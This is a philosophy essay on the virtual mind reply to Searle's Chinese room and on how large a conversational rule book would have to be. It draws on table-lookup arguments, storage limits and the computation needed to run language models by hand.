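Marvin Minsky suggested a virtual mind reply as soon as Searle's argument appeared in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. John McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) gives another early version, for the case where the operator has memorised the rule book. McCarthy calls the operator Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. He says everyone will agree that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but he holds that Jekyll does, provided Jekyll meets certain other conditions for understanding. Unlike Stevenson's characters, who take turns with the body, these two would have to be active together, because Jekyll would exist only as long as Hyde kept working.

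Tim Maudlin took up the idea in a 1989 paper about whether a machine made of water buckets could be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his verdict that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", meaning separate minds that exist at the same time in one physical system. Maudlin's paper attacks the view that computation is enough for consciousness, so he had no obvious motive for finding fault with an ally's argument.

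The computer scientist Donald Perlis applied Maudlin's point to the memorised version in the exchange with Hayes and colleagues. In his account, Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which produces a second mind by working through the rules, so the two don't run side by side. Perlis imagines Searle painstakingly moving his mouth to make noises that sound odd to him. The second mind would know that they were Mandarin words but nothing of Searle's effort. Perlis thinks the computational theory predicts this, because a low-level process doesn't take part in the mental life it supports.

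John Haugeland applied his objection about the central processor to the memorised version too. He said that Searle is just consciously carrying out the operations that, according to the theory, implement another mind, so Searle's own failure to understand is irrelevant. David Chalmers similarly described the operator as a "demon" who merely makes the causal steps happen, and said that the organisation that would give rise to the Chinese experiences is different from the one that gives rise to the demon's own. This seems to describe the theory correctly, but Searle denies that the operations would implement a mind at all.

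Ned Block and Cole both compare the man who has memorised the program to someone with multiple personality. On their view, there would be two people in his head, one who speaks only English and one who speaks only Chinese, so we couldn't infer from the first one's ignorance of Chinese that the second doesn't understand it. Harnad objected that multiple personality normally results from causes such as early sexual abuse, and that there is no reason to expect it from memorising symbols. He has a point, and Searle can say that both personalities depend on the causal powers of the brain they share. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a program could produce a second person, though it does make it harder to assume that one head can contain only one.

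Hayes objected instead that the operator in Searle's argument isn't running the program. Someone who reads rules, finds them tedious and could stop for a nap is only simulating a computer, as a programmer does when he traces through code with a pencil. Hayes thought that for the program really to run, it would have to take the man over, leaving him in a kind of coma, and that it would then be natural to describe him as having a split personality. He wondered whether the Chinese speaker, if asked what was in his left trouser pocket, would deny all knowledge of trousers, or whether Searle's hand would go down to look without Searle knowing why.

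Block replied that no coma is needed, because deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them. Harnad added that it would be arbitrary to say a machine moving the beads of an abacus implements a program while a person making the same movements doesn't. Block and Harnad seem to be right, at least if one accepts functionalism, since a functionalist can't easily reject an implementation over what carries it out. But this helps Searle little, because a second mind is still possible if the operator does run the program.

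### Whether the operator would know

Unlike all these replies, *Searle's Chinese Box* (Hauser 1997) doesn't accept the operator's word that he understands nothing, and suggests that he may understand unconsciously. Ordinarily, when someone knows no Chinese, it is apparent both to him and to anyone who questions him. Searle designed his example so that the operator seems to himself not to understand, but seems to his questioners to understand perfectly. Hauser calls the step from seeming not to understand to not understanding "objectionably theory dependent", because it gives the first-person report priority, which functionalists and behaviourists don't. The experiment therefore can't decide fairly between their theories and Searle's.

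Hauser supports this with two examples of people who worked without knowing what their work meant. The people who followed Turing's wartime instructions for deciphering German messages included Wrens, women serving with the Royal Navy. According to Hauser, who cites Andrew Hodges's biography, Turing conjectured that they were doing something intellectual without being aware of it. When Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were designing a program to imitate human problem solving, they recorded people talking through logical deductions without knowing what the symbols meant. Newell and Simon treated these as real deductions. Rapaport gives a similar example of someone who adds two numbers by pressing the calculator buttons he is told to press, and who might deny that he is adding.

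These examples show that people can decipher, deduce and add without knowing that they are doing so, but not that people can understand without knowing it. A Wren who knew no German could decipher a German message without understanding it. Similarly, the operator might really be answering questions in Chinese without understanding them.

Searle answered, in a 1988 essay that Hauser quotes, that the story reminds us of a "conceptual truth" about syntax and understanding, and doesn't depend on an intuition that he fails to understand Chinese. This is his third axiom again, and Hauser gives the functionalist reply that a running program is more than syntax. Searle also had a more general reason for trusting the operator. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguished the intrinsic meaning that a thought has in itself from the derived meaning that marks on paper have only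 because people interpret them. He identified intrinsic meaning with conscious meaning and believed that the mind consists of conscious experience "right down to the ground". If so, the operator is the right person to ask. But the Chinese room gives someone who doesn't already hold this view of the mind no reason to adopt it.

Harnad is more willing to accept unconscious understanding, but only in beings capable of conscious understanding, and only where it could become conscious. A French speaker who is asleep still understands French because she can wake up and use it, whereas the operator has no such understanding of Chinese to bring to mind. This view fits how we usually talk about understanding, although Hauser would probably call it another assumption about the mind.

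A simpler defence of Searle doesn't rely on introspection. Suppose a note in Chinese warns that the building is on fire. The operator will send out a reply that expresses alarm, but he will stay in his chair. If someone asks him in English what the last story was about, he can't say. Anyone can observe these failures, and they support the ordinary judgement that the operator doesn't understand Chinese. The outward evidence is therefore less one-sided than Hauser suggests.

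Someone who believes there are two minds would expect the same failures, which is a problem for Searle. The Chinese answers draw on one another, so an answer on Tuesday can use what someone told the room on Monday. But they don't draw on anything the operator knows, and he can't draw on them.

### The charge of added metaphysics

Harnad saw no need for a second mind. In the exchange with Hayes and colleagues, he called virtual understanding "an extra gratuitous step". A program that passes the Turing test produces symbols that we can systematically interpret as the words of someone who understands, but it doesn't follow that anyone does understand. Ignoring that difference, he said, would be like ignoring the difference between a real fire and a simulated one. Before Searle, nobody could contradict those who credited computers with understanding. Searle imagined himself inside the machine,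 as a witness who could report that he didn't understand, and Harnad accused Hayes and Perlis of looking for grounds to disqualify him.

Perlis answered that he wasn't trying to prove that a second mind exists. He only meant that Searle had assumed its absence, and that putting a man in the room makes the computational theory no less plausible than it was before. A little probability theory makes his complaint more precise. Let $V$ be the claim that running the program creates a Chinese-speaking mind distinct from the operator, and $D$ the operator's sincere denial that he understands Chinese. By Bayes' theorem,

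$$\frac{P(V \mid D)}{P(\neg V \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid V)}{P(D \mid \neg V)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(\neg V)}.$$

The operator would deny understanding Chinese whether or not there was a second mind, so $P(D \mid V)$ and $P(D \mid \neg V)$ are about equal, and his denial leaves the odds of a second mind essentially unchanged. Harnad may be right that those odds were always poor, but then the case against a second mind rests on whatever made them poor, not on his denial.

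Harnad's own reason for thinking them poor is that symbols get their meaning from connections with the world, which the program lacks. He recommends translating any system we're tempted to credit with a mind into a code we can't read, and restoring the interpretation only to the extent that the system deals with real objects. This usefully guards against being charmed by fluent prose, but it would also make a letter from a human stranger look like squiggles, so losing the temptation to see a mind doesn't show that there isn't one. Harnad also asks whether, if he does mathematics by rote without understanding it, a virtual mind inside him understands it. Defenders of virtual minds will surely want to say no, but they must then explain how much more a program has to do before a mind appears.

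Defenders of the virtual mind reply also have to explain what the new mind is. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there can be no thought without a thinking being, and asks what being could become intelligent when someone programs a computer. It might be the computer, a part of it, the program or something else, and he finds a satisfying account hard to find. Rapaport first said that the process is what understands. In a letter to Cole that accompanied his comments, he said instead that understanding is a process but the machine is what understands, and that if a virtual machine understands, so does every machine beneath it. On that view the operator understands Chinese after all, and the virtual mind reply loses its main attraction, that it can accept his claim that he doesn't. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person is a brain, a body or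 something else, but nobody takes this as evidence that people don't think.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued against a second mind in 2002, using a version of the Chinese gym enlarged to the size of India, with its inhabitants doing the processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found it very implausible that carrying out the program should be accompanied by "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that didn't affect the consciousness of the person doing the work. But the supposed mind wouldn't quite be disembodied, since it would depend on the people, their messages and their records, and would stop if they stopped work. And, as in the original gym, each person would do too little of the work to notice what the whole system was doing. Penrose also has a separate argument, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that computation can't account for consciousness.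 If that argument succeeded, it would rule out virtual minds without the India example.

### An experiment

In 2005 Christian Kaernbach published an attempt to test the virtual mind theory on real people. He used the arithmetic of a finite field, a limited set of numbers in which adding or multiplying any two gives another number in the set. In the field with five elements, for example, 3 + 4 = 2, because counting starts again from 0 after 4. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters in the questions, the rules and the answers. His participants worked from a table of rules until they knew it by heart, much as Searle's operator memorises the rule book. Only the control group knew what the letters stood for.

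The uninformed participants learned to give the right answers but reported no knowledge of what the answers meant, which agrees with what Searle says about the operator. To look for understanding that they couldn't report, Kaernbach compared how long the two groups took over different problems. If the uninformed participants had tacitly grasped the arithmetic, one might expect them to be quick or slow on the same problems as the informed participants. The two groups' times did correlate quite highly, but Kaernbach attributed this to memory load and to priming, in which one response makes another easier, and neither requires any grasp of meaning. He found no trace of tacit understanding and concluded against the virtual mind theory.

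The experiment doesn't really test that theory. Its defenders claim that a mind might arise from a program capable of open-ended conversation, with memories and opinions of its own, and they need not think that an addition table would produce one. Reaction times are also a poor way to detect a second mind. According to the theory, the right kind of symbol handling would itself produce the second mind, so the theory could be true even if symbol handling fully explained the timings. Kaernbach did test whether people who follow rules blindly absorb the meaning without noticing. His negative result is modest evidence against Hauser's suggestion that the operator might understand unconsciously, though learning a small table is very different from memorising a program that can converse in Chinese.

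## How large the rule book must be

The rule book could not be an answer table, a list that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output, because such a list wouldn't fit in the universe. Yet many readers picture the book this way, with the operator finding each Chinese question and copying out the answer beside it. On this picture it is hard to believe that anything in the room understands Chinese, because nothing happens there except looking things up. Searle never said that his rule book was an answer table. Schank's programs worked out their answers from a story and a script, and Searle let his opponents choose any program they liked. But he said little about what else the book might contain, so readers will probably imagine something simple.

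### Block's machine

The idea of conversing by looking up replies in a table is older than the Chinese room. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy were apparently the first to sketch it, in 1956, according to Shieber's *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). They thought that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would meet Turing's standard without fitting our usual idea of thinking.

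Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, turned this into an argument against behaviourism. He rejects the view that intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He defends "psychologism", the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He doesn't require the processing to resemble ours. If we traded with Martians and enjoyed their films, and then found that their minds worked on quite different principles, Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent.

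Block imagines a machine built for an hour-long Turing test to show that some kinds of processing do rule out intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes two versions. In the first, programmers record every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a remark, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth line. In the second version, the programmers write a single reply to each thing the judge might type at each point, which turns the list into a branching tree. They might base the replies on what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say.

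Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the only intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives out sensible replies that somebody else thought up. But the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions, whereas the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. So the machine itself has the capacity to reply sensibly for an hour, and Block concludes that this capacity isn't enough for intelligence.

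McDermott has the machine's table include a time for every character, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The table would also go out of date, and a judge who asked about the morning's news might soon notice. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, goes further and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, Block hasn't found a case of perfect behaviour without intelligence. He could answer that the programmers might have guessed the news correctly, since his argument requires only that the machine be possible.

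### Counting the entries

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of different sequences of 100 words is

$$10{,}000^{100} = (10^4)^{100} = 10^{400}.$$

In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) uses a figure of $10^{400}$ entries for a table with one entry for each possible 100-word conversation. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so even if every atom held one entry, the table would need $10^{320}$ universes.

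The table would be far too large even if it left out gibberish, which makes up most of those sequences and which a judge is free to type. Shannon estimated that English carries only about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, because so much of it is predictable. This is as if a writer had $2^5 = 32$ equally likely words to choose from at each point instead of 10,000. There would then be $2^{500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$, conversations of 100 words.

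The tree version is smaller still because it stores only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's words multiply the entries. If he contributes 50 of the 100 words, the number of entries falls to $2^{250}$, or about $2 \times 10^{75}$, roughly 50,000 times smaller than the number of atoms. On this very generous count, a table for 100 words would fit in the universe if each entry took up only one atom. But if the conversation runs to 200 words and the judge again contributes half, the number of entries is back to $3 \times 10^{150}$.

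McDermott estimates the size of a table for a whole hour. He allows the judge up to 500 characters at a time, made up mostly of the 10,000 commonest words, with a few invented names and some punctuation. This gives about $10^{367}$ possible remarks at each turn. Fifty turns make more than $10^{18{,}000}$ entries. (McDermott's own total is about $10^{17{,}500}$, which seems to be a slip, but nothing depends on it.)

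### What the universe could store

One atom might hold more than one entry, so Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimated the most information the universe could hold. Physics suggests that no store could use regions smaller than about $10^{-35}$ metres across, because resolving anything smaller would take enough energy to create a black hole. One bit per region of this size gives $10^{105}$ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us since the Big Bang has a volume of at most about $10^{79}$ cubic metres, so it could hold at most about $10^{184}$ bits. Shieber rounds this up to $10^{200}$.

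A table that covers $2^n$ different inputs needs at least $2^n$ bits, so a table of $10^{200}$ bits can handle inputs of at most $\log_2 10^{200}$ bits, or a little over 660. At five bits a word, this is fewer than 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

In a follow-up paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives the length of the longest test that a table could pass as

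$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}.$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the store, $\alpha$ depends on how densely it holds information, and $\beta$ is the rate at which speech conveys information, about 17 bits per second. A store as large as the universe could hold a table for about 37 seconds of speech. Making the universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds, because each further second of speech multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000.

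A store of that size would be useless, since a signal could take billions of years to fetch an entry. When Shieber requires the signal to arrive during the test, the limit falls to about 27 seconds and no longer depends on the age of the universe. A stricter bound on storage, based on a region's surface area instead of its volume, reduces the limit to 18 seconds. A more realistic machine, with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would run out of storage in under six seconds.

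A table that covered only some of the possible inputs would work only if the judge didn't ask about too many of the others, and Shieber uses a statistical calculation to argue that this is unlikely. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible inputs, and a judge tries it on $k$ of them chosen at random. The chance that it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than $e^{-k/16}$, which for a thousand trials is about one in $10^{27}$. Real judges don't choose at random, and a table of common openings might survive a few polite exchanges, but a judge can easily go beyond it by inventing a name or asking about a large number.

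Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, supposes that two people would exchange at most $10^{20}$ bits before one had enough evidence that the other was conscious. He imagines a table that lists the right next action for every possible history of their conversation. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle use it. Anyone who wants to prove that no computer could pass the Turing test therefore has to consider the resources it would take, not just what computers can compute. Aaronson adds that the table wouldn't fit in the observed universe. He cites a cosmological limit of roughly $10^{122}$ bits for any observable process, and at five bits a word, a table covering conversations of about 80 words would reach that limit.

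Unlike many results in complexity theory, none of these calculations assumes anything unproved about which problems are hard for computers. One such assumption was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow described the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The refutation doesn't affect the size of an answer table, because counting the entries takes only multiplication.

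Showing that every program for conversation must be enormous would be much harder. Aaronson considers the speculation that any program that passed the Turing test would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, so that no program could do much better than the table. He saw little hope of proving this, since nobody has yet proved even that P differs from NP, which would mean that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. The speculation looks much less plausible now that language models can hold long conversations.

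### The Summation Room

If the rule book isn't a table, it is hard to say what memorising it would do to a person. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, tries to avoid this difficulty by replacing Chinese with arithmetic. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add is given twenty ten-digit numbers and follows a book to produce their sum. Levesque asks whether memorising the book would teach the person to add. He calls a book Type 1 if it wouldn't and Type 2 if it would.

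Book A is an answer table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter that matches the first number, then to the section that matches the second, and eventually reaches a sum, which he copies out. Levesque thinks it uncontroversial that the person isn't adding, any more than if he had phoned a friend for the answer. Memorising the book wouldn't change this, so Book A is Type 1. But the twenty numbers have 200 digits between them, so the book needs $10^{200}$ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at $10^{100}$, far above the usual estimate, and even then each atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ sums.

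Book B is more like a pamphlet, with four short procedures:

1. A 10 × 10 grid gives a two-digit number for any two digits. For 7 and 8 it gives 15.
2. To combine 7 with 058, the person looks up 7 and 8, gets 15, and keeps the 5. He looks up 1 and 5, gets 06, and keeps the 6. He looks up 0 and 0, gets 00, and writes down 065.
3. He repeats this down a column of twenty digits.
4. He works through the ten columns from right to left. He writes down the last digit of each column's result and takes the other two into the next column, until he reaches the leftmost column and writes down its result in full.

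These instructions never mention addition, and Levesque notes that the book could disguise the digits as unfamiliar symbols. He argues that anyone who memorises the book knows how to add, even if they have never heard of addition. He compares this person to Bob, who speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language. Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, but he may not be aware that he does.

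Books C and D lie between the two. Book D takes the digits in pairs and uses a 100 × 100 grid, which amounts to adding in base 100. Book C relies on a device that stores the sums of all $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, about the limit of what anyone could build when Levesque was writing. He counts both as Type 2 because the person still breaks the problem into parts and combines the results. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same device would give the answer in one step, and he would deny that its user could add. He cares about general competence. Perhaps one more page would let Book B handle any list of numbers, but nobody could adapt Book A this way.

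Levesque concludes that there are no Type 1 books for the Summation Room. Nobody can store all the answers, so any book that works must break the numbers up and combine the results, and he would call any such general method addition, however bizarre. A long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese is far more complicated than a sum, so he sees no reason to believe that a Type 1 book for Chinese exists. His answer to internalisation is therefore that a person who memorised a book that worked would understand Chinese.

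This is convincing about sums because being able to add is little more than getting the right sums by a general method. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding Chinese is more than getting the right replies by a general method. Levesque says he needn't distinguish between knowing how to speak a language, understanding it and being intelligent, but the distinction matters here. Suppose the digits in Book B are replaced by symbols its user doesn't recognise, and he has three coins in one pocket and four in another. The book won't help him find out how many coins he has, because he doesn't know that its symbols stand for quantities. Kaernbach's participants, who learned an arithmetic of letters by heart, were in much the same position. Searle could accept that such a person can add, and say that the operator can likewise answer questions in Chinese without understanding them.

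### Sums in Chinese

Choi points out that people outside the Chinese room can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567. There are infinitely many such questions, so a book with a finite number of pages can't list an answer to each. The arithmetic part of the book must therefore contain an algorithm, a general procedure that produces answers the book doesn't list. Choi applies the same reasoning to questions about geography, history and imaginary situations, though arithmetic is the clearest case.

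This shows only that no table could answer every possible question. A finite table could cover everything that might come up in a real test, because the test must end and no judge can type an infinitely long number. Physical limits on storage rule out such a table for all but very short tests.

Choi also proposes a measure of how far a system $S$ goes beyond memorising:

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)},$$

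where $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce and $C(S)$ is the length of its full description. A table has to grow with every answer, so its score falls towards zero. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, by Choi's estimate, and works for numbers of any length, so its score rises without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a subject when this happens. By this standard an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, because longer numbers would need a larger circuit.

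Choi thinks the argument refutes Searle's third axiom, that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, in subjects with definite right answers. But this depends on treating meaning in those subjects as the choice and ordering of functions that produce correct outputs. Accepting that account already means giving up Searle's axiom, so Searle would reject it. The claim that a workable rule book must contain general procedures is much safer, because it doesn't depend on any theory of meaning.

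### Inside real rule books

In 2009 Levesque asked whether a rule book for Chinese conversation could exist. Language models are now, in effect, such rule books. Choi puts the size of one at about $10^{12}$ parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. A person could in principle do its calculations by hand, though this would take an extremely long time. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity to find out how it gets its answers.

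In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two pathways in parallel. One roughly estimates the total. The other works out the last digit, using something like a table entry for the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. The researchers found the same last-digit machinery at work in texts that don't look like sums, for example when the model predicted a journal's year of publication from its volume number. But when they asked the model how it had added the numbers, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1.

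In a follow-up, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the same model breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to track how many characters are already in the line, and it represents this number as a position along a curve in its internal space. It can estimate whether the next word will fit by comparing that position with a similar representation of the line's width.

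These methods are closer to Book B than to Book A. The last-digit pathway resembles the pamphlet's 10 × 10 grid, and the model combines its result with other information instead of looking up the whole answer. This supports Choi's claim that a workable book contains general procedures, although no teacher may recognise them. It doesn't show that the model can add numbers of any length. A single pass through the network couldn't, because it performs a fixed amount of computation, so for long sums the model has to write out intermediate steps, much as the operator uses scratch paper. The model's mistaken account of carrying the 1 shows that a model's fluent answers about itself can be poor evidence of how it works.

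### Whether a compact book must understand

According to Aaronson, many critics complain that Searle's story encourages us to picture a very simple program, like the answer table. They say we could explain the success of a compact and efficient program only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts, can learn and reason, and has many other features we would expect of a mind.

An example from McDermott shows how making the book smaller pushes it in this direction. A judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The table needs a separate branch for every name that a judge might give, while a more compact program stores the name in one place and retrieves it when the judge asks. This is a simple kind of memory, but a program that can follow a long conversation has to keep track of much more, including what the speakers have agreed on and what each of them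 wants.

Aaronson finds this reply to Searle "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to endorse it. The reply seems to imply that a compact program would be conscious *because* it was compact, while an enormous table that gave the same answers would not be conscious. His caution seems right, since a pocket calculator is also compact and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. The critics can answer that a calculator doesn't hold conversations, and that a program's range of abilities matters as well as its size. But they still need a reason to think that enough memory, reasoning and representation of the right kind would amount to understanding.

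Searle meant his argument to cover every program, however compact. He can agree that the rule book must have procedures for adding numbers, remembering names and working out who "he" refers to. The operator carries out these procedures by matching shapes and still understands no Chinese. The size of the table therefore doesn't refute Searle's argument.

A compact rule book weakens one reason for accepting the argument. The operator doesn't understand Chinese, and if the book is a table of finished answers, it seems obvious that nothing else in the room could either. But a compact book contains procedures whose results depend on one another in ways that neither the operator nor the reader can easily follow. Someone may still feel sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but they can't base that confidence on the idea that the operator only looks up answers.

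### A merely possible table

Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. Under that definition, anything with the capacity would have to be intelligent, even in an imaginary universe with room for the table. Block suggested that our own universe might have room for it. If matter in some region were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber objects that the bound based on surface area holds however finely matter can be divided. But Block could avoid this objection by imagining his machine in a universe with different laws.

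However, Turing may not have been offering a definition. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, whatever does well in his test thinks. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* also reports Copeland's view that Turing's remarks in a 1952 radio broadcast suggest a reply to table machines, based on the practical limits of storage. This is a good defence of the test as a source of evidence. If a real machine passed a long and unrestricted test, we could be confident that it wasn't using an answer table, though we would have to rule out other tricks separately.

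The possible table also does less for Searle than for Block. Let $P(C)$ mean that program $C$ passes the Turing test, and let $R$ and $U$ stand for running a program and thereby understanding, as before. Someone who holds that passing the test is always enough is committed to

$$\forall C\; \big(P(C) \rightarrow \Box\, \forall x\, (R(x,C) \rightarrow U(x))\big),$$

that every program which passes gives understanding to whatever runs it. One unintelligent table is enough to refute this. But strong AI makes the weaker claim that there is *some* program which gives understanding to whatever runs it. A defender of strong AI can agree with Block that the table has the intelligence of a toaster and say that the right program is a different one.

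### The table as an optimised mind

McDermott, unlike almost everyone else who has discussed the table, doubts that it must be unintelligent. He first asks who would write the entries. If a team of actors wrote them, he argues, the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay. An actor who replied to the judge directly would obviously be cheating. So would $10^{367}$ tiny actors who each prepared a reply to one possible remark just before the judge typed it, or a larger team that stayed two remarks ahead. McDermott sees no point at which preparing further ahead would stop being cheating, so he disqualifies a table written by actors.

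He then describes another way to produce the table. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and is intelligent if she is. (He leaves conscious experience aside.) The program loops through reading a remark, revising its beliefs, replying and waiting for the next remark. Compilers, which turn programs into a form that a computer can run, sometimes speed up a loop by writing out several repetitions in a row. Because the test lasts only an hour, a compiler with unlimited resources could write out every repetition for every possible remark. It could then keep simplifying the program until all that remained was an answer table, which gives a reply for each series of remarks the judge might type.

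None of these changes affects what the program would say, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which it would lose its intelligence. He concludes that the table could be an "optimized" version of a mind, with whatever mental states the original program had. He thinks people dismiss the table because they imagine a person looking things up and ask what that person would understand. Searle, in his view, makes the same mistake with the operator.

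But a gradual change can still make a difference, as a man can go bald one hair at a time. To replace the model's reasoning with a table of finished replies, the compiler also has to work out what the model would say at every point in every possible conversation, and it is hard to see how it could do this without in effect running the model. If running the model amounts to thinking, the thinking has already happened by the time the table is complete, and the table only records it. McDermott rejects the actors' table for much the same reason. He calls the compiler's changes "perfectly mindless", but that is doubtful if they include running a mind on everything a judge could say to it.

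Block's verdict on the table may therefore be right, but on McDermott's assumptions it doesn't help Searle. Block says the machine displays only the intelligence of its programmers. If the compiler produced the table from a model of Aunt Bertha, the machine would display the intelligence of that model, which is itself a program.

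## Speed, size and carrying out a program by hand

Searle's operator appears to work at about the pace of a clerk. He consults a book, copies out some characters and passes back a reply while somebody waits outside. A person could carry out a conversational program with pencil and paper, but he would die long before he finished a word. Several critics think the story owes much of its appeal to making the work look so much smaller than it would be.

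### One word by hand

Some companies publish the parameters of their language models, so anyone can work out how long the calculation would take by hand. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Most of the parameters are in separate groups, called experts, and the model selects a few of these groups for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, for a smaller model of this kind, that the amount of computation depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, but the memory has to hold all the parameters.

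Each active parameter takes about two operations, because the operator multiplies it by another number and adds the result to a running total. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) gives a formula for the part of each layer that relates a token to the rest of the text:

$$F_{\text{attn}} = 4d^2(1 + r) + 4sd.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, $r$ is smaller when the layer uses fewer parameters, and $s$ is the number of tokens in the text. This part of the layer has $2d^2(1+r)$ parameters, so the first term is two operations per parameter. The second term grows with the length of the conversation. The Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 61 layers and a $d$ of 7,168. In a model of that size, the second term adds only about 3 per cent to the work for a text of 1,000 tokens.

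If the operator performs one operation a second and never sleeps, a token from Kimi K2 takes him

$$\frac{2 \times 32 \times 10^9 \text{ seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds per year}} \approx 2{,}000 \text{ years}.$$

At one operation a second, a person would need about 1,900 years to produce one token by hand from a model with 30 billion active parameters. The model's successor uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*, so one token would take 6,600 years. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes the successor as the largest open-weight release as of July 2026. Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in a second, so most people would take even longer.

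Suppose someone asks the operator his favourite colour, as in Searle's 1990 version, and the question and answer total 15 tokens. He has to process the question as well as produce the answer, so with Kimi K2 the exchange takes him about 30,000 years, and he would have had to start during the last ice age to finish today.

If all eight billion people on Earth helped him and shared the work perfectly, they could produce a token every eight seconds. But Searle would then lose his main improvement on Dneprov's stadium, which was to have one person perform every step.

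These figures strengthen the judgement that the operator would not understand Chinese, since he would hardly ever see a Chinese character. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that GPT-2, an early and much smaller model, turns each token into a list of 768 numbers before doing anything else with it. The operator would look up a list like this for each token, multiply and add for two thousand years, and then convert the result back into a character. He could not tell from the arithmetic whether he was processing Chinese or forecasting the weather, so it is very hard to see how he would pick up any Chinese this way.

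But the figures make the rest of the room harder to judge at a glance. At eight bits each, Kimi K2's trillion parameters take up 8 trillion bits, or a terabyte. Printed a thousand to a page, the parameters would fill a million volumes of a thousand pages each. Searle's "bits of paper" would make up a large library, and the operator would need 32,000 volumes' worth of numbers for every token.

### Memorising the library

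Internalisation requires the operator to memorise the program's rules and parameters. The rules for multiplying and adding are short enough to learn, but memorising the parameters at one a second would take him about 32,000 years.

It is less clear whether they would fit in his head. Churchland and Churchland (1990) estimate in *Could a Machine Think?* that the human brain has $10^{11}$ neurons with an average of more than $10^3$ connections each. That is at least $10^{14}$ connections, or about a hundred for every parameter in Kimi K2, so a brain isn't obviously too small. But we can't tell how much a person can learn from the number of connections alone. The man's connections already serve everything else he knows and does, and nobody can set them individually as an engineer sets a computer's parameters.

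In the memorised version of the Chinese room, a man who had learned a trillion numbers would attend to only one of them at any moment. Searle could still say that the whole system was inside him, but the man would be poorly placed to report on what it was doing, much as someone who reads one letter of a novel a day is poorly placed to report on its plot. This version is easy to accept if we instead picture an actor who has learned a long part, because there is plainly much more to the actor than his lines.

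### The luminous room

The Churchlands, both philosophers, published their article beside Searle's in *Scientific American*. They set their best-known example shortly after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An imaginary critic argues against him in the same form as Searle's three axioms:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
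3. Forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it.

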